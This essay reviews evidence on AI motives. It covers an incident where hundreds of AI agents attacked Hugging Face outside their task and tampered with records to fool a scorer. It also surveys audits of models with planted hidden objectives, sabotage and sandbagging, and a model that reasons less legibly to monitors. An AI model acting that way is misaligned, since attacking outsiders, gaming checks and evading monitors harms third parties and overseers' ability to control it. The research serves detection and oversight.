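At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons. The claim that they wanted to understand the scorer is therefore about their main motive, which the AI system identified as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. It also found that the model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading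 about. A label might therefore repeat an agent's justification instead of identifying its motive. (How far written reasoning reflects what drives a model's choices is a separate problem.)

### What the split between participants and others shows

About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The other 500 seem to have stayed out far more because of timing than because they refused. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active while it was under way. More than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not. Most of the other non-participants had probably stopped running before the attack or never had much chance to join it.

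The agents also look much more restrained if the denominator is every agent OpenAI launched. There were tens of thousands, so the 700 were at most a few per cent. But most of the others never used the message board, so their absence from the attack is little evidence of what they would have done if they had found the board.

A participation rate above 90% suggests that the agents shared a disposition, and about 95% of those involved were copies of a single research model. But these were not hundreds of independent decisions, because the agents read the same messages and could see what others were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. We cannot tell from the record how many would have attacked Hugging Face if each had been alone.

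Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but could help the others, and METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. This doesn't fit well with a purely selfish goal of passing the test. The agents may have learned to cooperate, since one researcher told METR that they had been trained to work with other agents. Some may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. In several cases the agent gave up little, because it already believed that it could no longer pass.

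The transcripts are clearer about whether the agents thought they had permission. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and METR found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third stopped another agent from emailing a researcher under false pretences. Such objections seldom changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

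The agents also tried to disguise what they were doing, mostly from software. At least 20% showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, they always said they wanted to fool the test's scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. A plan to deceive their human overseers is therefore a poor explanation of the incident as a whole, though METR could not rule out that its searches had missed more serious cases.

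The investigation did not cover how the agents had acquired these dispositions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. The behaviour therefore predates the test and can't be entirely due to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

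### False beliefs and suggestive words

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models were wrongly told they were offline in a misconfigured test. A model given this false information may attack a real system because it mistakes the system for part of the exercise. One of the models stopped when it found it was online.

The model's decision to stop is informative because its belief changed during the episode while its task stayed the same. If it had wanted to harm outsiders, learning that the target was real would not have given it a reason to stop. But many of the Hugging Face agents knew they had gone beyond their task and carried on. One model's decision does not show that the others would have stopped too, and a false belief does not explain what a model does after it learns the truth.

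OpenAI's six incident reports of September 2026 include a case in which a model wrote instructions to itself about being "freed". OpenAI observed no change in the model's behaviour afterwards. If the instructions had expressed a strong aim to escape, the model would probably have acted differently after writing them, for example by trying to get around its restrictions. The lack of change makes it more likely that the model was imitating a familiar kind of story. The model could still have an aim that would affect its behaviour only when an opportunity arose. To test for that, OpenAI would have to give it such an opportunity in a sealed environment.

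### The warning from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In the most famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her trainers thought she had composed a new phrase, but nobody had calculated how often a chimpanzee that signed all day would produce such a pair by chance.

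Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to confirm these claims, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, with little or no grammar. The simpler explanation that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted fitted the records well.

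Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, do not specify what would count as scheming, and describe results in terms that presuppose intentions. For example, one study of models that cheat at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could just as well be a bad one.

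They make a similar point about shutdown experiments. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If it recommends each of them some of the time, nobody would call this a threat to humanity, yet it may be resolving conflicting instructions in the same way as a model that sometimes prevents its own shutdown. The shutdown case could seem alarming only because of the story around the choice.

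DeepMind's reanalysis is the kind of control that this criticism calls for, and its results largely support the criticism in that case. But the analogy leaves out the consequences, since a model that resolves a conflict badly could do far more harm when the subject is the off switch than when it is dessert. The analogy is a good argument against inferring a survival drive, but it does not show that the behaviour is safe.

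Some of the criticism does not apply to the Hugging Face incident either. No researcher wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking the company, and METR counted how many took part. Other parts of the criticism still apply, because there was no control group, the AI system that labelled the motives may have accepted the agents' own descriptions of themselves, and the most vivid quotations were selected from a very large record.

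### When one episode is enough

Safety researchers can reply that they cannot always wait for controlled experiments, because a rare failure may be the one that matters. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A single episode also refutes any claim that a model never does something or cannot do it.

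Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal risks. They compare interpreting an anecdote to judging a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and we need to see more calls to know which. They also object to lowering the standard of evidence when the possible harm is great, because this makes researchers more likely to see what they fear.

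The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what to believe from what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $1,000 loss if a suspected motive is real. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of that motive is above 0.1%. An overseer can therefore act on a single suspicious episode and still think an innocent explanation is much more likely.

Choosing a lasting remedy requires knowing more about why the Hugging Face agents attacked. If they attacked because their tasks were impossible, removing those tasks would help. If they attacked because other agents were doing so, keeping them apart would matter more. If training had taught them to pursue a score by any means, neither change would prevent similar behaviour on other jobs. The transcripts contain some evidence for each explanation, and all three may apply to many of the agents.

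Investigators could distinguish between the possible explanations by giving copies of the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without messages from other agents, and truthfully telling some copies that nobody would check how they found the answer. METR could not do this because it had no way to query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

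## Evidence from inside the model and from models with known goals

METR could study only what the Hugging Face agents had written and done. Researchers with access to a model can also record its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and change them to see how its behaviour responds. This can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, because two models may produce that behaviour in different ways. Researchers test these methods on models in which they have planted a goal.

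### Deciding which signal is the goal

Suppose two coding agents behave identically in every possible situation, and both delete a file when the disk is nearly full. The first predicts how much space each action would free and picks the action with the highest prediction. The second looks up its response in a long stored list of situations. No behavioural test can distinguish them, but a researcher might find the predictions among the first agent's activations. If the researcher raises the prediction for deleting another file and the agent deletes that file instead, the agent uses these predictions to decide. The second agent makes no such predictions, and better planning would not lead it to new ways of freeing space.

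The Armstrong-Mindermann theorems do not rule this out, because they concern only behaviour. But examining the model's internals raises a similar problem. The first agent's computation fits both a competent pursuit of free space and a perfectly incompetent attempt to avoid it, so a researcher still has to assume that the agent is roughly competent.

A signal may also represent something other than a goal, such as a belief about what the user wants or a forecast of the agent's own next action. The probes that predicted fitted values in the choice experiments do not rule out these possibilities. Changing the facts can help distinguish them from a goal. If the agent learns that deleting the file would free no space, a signal that forecasts deletion should fall, while one that represents the value the agent places on free space should stay the same.

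Common tools for interpreting models often measure something other than what decides the answer, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues found in *Pando* (2026). They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car, by a hidden rule. Each question listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. For some of the models trained on the car question, the researchers measured how strongly each tool pointed to each fact. One tool, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of a model into words as if they came from its last layer. Its scores mostly reflected what the question was about. Which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variance, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, came much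 closer to showing what decided the answer, with figures of 3% and 56%.

### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective, then trained it to hide that objective when questioned. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

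The study also introduced a way around the concealment. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, and training had taught this one to keep its objective out of those replies. An auditor can instead have the model write the user's next message, where it may not conceal the objective. For the same reason, Marks and colleagues also gave the model text to continue without any chat format.

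Because the teams did not know the answer, they could not read it into ambiguous evidence, as the trainers of signing chimpanzees may have done. But the sample was small, and three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other objectives. A team cannot repeat the exercise once it has learned the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

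In another 2025 audit, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either sample conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained each version to deny the behaviour in two different ways, which gave 56 models. The tougher method rewarded denials and also penalised confessions that an automated questioner extracted.

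An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
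| Continuing a reply whose first words the investigator supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models given the tougher training.

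One planted behaviour depends on a hidden condition. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who waited for this condition to come up by chance would probably miss it. The investigator rarely discovered the behaviour through chat, and none of the tools for examining activations helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

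Useful evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right answer. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, one tool correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. It also never had the model continue raw text in two-thirds of the investigations where it could. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools, including those that read activations.

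*Pando* separates the value of the tools from the value of what a model says about itself. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with one further source of information, and predicted its other answers:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
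|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it told the truth, but worse than not asking when it didn't. Relevance patching improved the predictions by about the same amount whatever the model said, which is what an overseer would want from internal evidence. But the improvement was small, and no method got above 61% for rules that used four facts.

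### What a failed search proves

A planted goal shows how often a method misses something that is there. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A method that finds such goals with probability s, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

P(hidden goal | nothing found) = 0.2(1 − s) / (0.2(1 − s) + 0.8)

If the success rate s is 35.5%, the rate for chat alone in *AuditBench*, the probability falls only from 20% to 14%. If s is 58%, it falls to 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% requires a success rate of about 96%. A method that never finds planted goals would leave it at 20%.

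Repeating a weak method helps when an investigation fails through bad luck, but much less when the method is badly suited to finding the behaviour. If every investigation had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of 16 would almost certainly find the behaviour. But success rates varied widely. With chat alone, the investigator found one model family's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations and another's habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. In one version of the models that oppose AI regulation, it succeeded once in 16 investigations.

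The *AuditBench* rates also don't count false alarms. The investigator always made ten guesses, and would have made ten about a harmless model too. Someone auditing a real model would have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless models. The person identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. With so few models, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they were doing, so we can't infer how well the audit would detect saboteurs that had been.

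### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

Developers care about goals that arise by accident in ordinary training, and these could be harder or easier to find than goals trained in deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a goal that emerges over long training may leave more scattered traces.

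Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, provide evidence that the goals planted in model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave for research, are often too easy to find. They made 61 small models with seven training methods. How readily tools could find the planted behaviour depended heavily on the method, even among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The behaviour was often harder to find when examples of it were added during a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, than when they were added afterwards.

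Planting a goal can also make a model harder to interpret by damaging it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace point out that *Pando* models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may give no reason when asked for one. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method based on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 models of the kind used in *The Model Organism Lottery*, it also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The logit lens might therefore work better on an undamaged model than on the models used to test it.

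Wang, Bau and Wallace planted medical biases in models, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the resulting models. The audits revealed more about a racial bias when the model had better medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias when the model had kept more of its conversational ability. No simple correction seems to cover both effects.

Researchers who plant a goal know what they trained the model on, but not exactly what it learned. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models contain an explicit version of the rule. The *AuditBench* models learned their behaviours as those of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and a model that plays a character with a secret loyalty may not have that loyalty in other roles. A successful audit identifies a trained disposition, which may or may not be a goal in any stronger sense.

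### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. Such reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what produced the action. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

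An admission can still be strong evidence. Suppose a model mentions a motive in 20% of the runs where it has that motive, and in 1% of the runs where it does not. A mention multiplies the odds that it has the motive by 20. Saying nothing multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8, so it hardly changes them.

How much the reasoning reveals also depends on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A plan to break into another company's servers takes many steps, so its purpose is likely to show up in the text, whereas a model can slightly prefer one job applicant over another without writing anything about it. Reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. According to *Lie to Me*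 (2026), a model's reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor.

Evidence from written reasoning has recently become weaker for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning contains less of what a monitor needs to detect misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, but it persisted in some tests. In one of these, adding a patient's opinion to a medical question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to support them independently of the opinion. Only a comparison of many runs with and without the opinion revealed its influence. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's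 did.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models problems along with a rule for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra obeyed an instruction to think about something else by describing sunlight on a desk, then answered a history question correctly. The text it wrote could have contributed little to that answer.

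OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results on evasion and control do come from such tests, but OpenAI also measured the decline in informative reasoning in tests without that instruction. It found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so plans that are long and difficult should still leave traces. But the range of tasks that Astra can do without any written reasoning has grown considerably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

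Even candid reasoning can fail to reveal a model's motive. In simulated cybersecurity tasks that the UK AI Security Institute ran for the same system card, Astra often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of the runs, it wrote about the scope every time, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. But it also often wrote that the environment might be simulated. An agent that attacks only targets it believes are fake has a different disposition from one that attacks regardless, and the institute is still running experiments to determine which describes Astra.

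### Words the model does not write

At Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read some of what a model represents but does not write. Their "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J, and converting the result into word scores in the model's usual way, gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For instance, the list included "halfway" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of a scoring system, and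 "secretly" and "trick" in another model disposed to write malicious code. The list included "fake" and "fictional" in some safety tests, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

The removal experiment shows that recognising a test affected what the model did, which reading the words alone does not show. An overseer could use the same approach to check whether a low rate of harm depends on the model noticing the test. The method could also help check written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection to follow a model's computation as it writes, and trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful.

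The word "secretly" could still reflect something secretive the model found in the code rather than an intention to deceive. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of what the model represents. Much of a model's processing takes place outside the representations that the lens detects. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked those representations, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. A simple habit, such as choosing whichever option comes first, might therefore never appear in the list.

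### From an internal signal to a motive

For the agent that deletes a file when the disk is nearly full, a good case for a hidden goal would combine several of these methods. The overseer would look for an internal signal that tracks the expected gain in free space across different jobs, then raise and lower it to see whether the agent's choices change accordingly. The overseer would also run the same procedure on copies trained to pursue free space as a goal and on copies trained only to react to a low-space warning. If the procedure could tell those copies apart, its result for the original agent would be much stronger evidence.

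Interventions can create misleading evidence. In *AuditBench*, models whose activations the researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. Similarly, an agent that starts deleting files when somebody greatly amplifies one of its signals may be reacting to activations that never occur in normal use. Making small changes, and comparing their effects with those of equally large changes to unrelated signals, would reduce this risk.

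An overseer who found the goal would know what the agent is likely to do on a full disk, including with tools it has not had before. The overseer would still have to count how many of the machines in use have full disks. Failing to find a goal would be reassuring only to the extent that the same search had found goals planted in similar models, and nobody yet knows how similar planted goals are to those that ordinary training produces.
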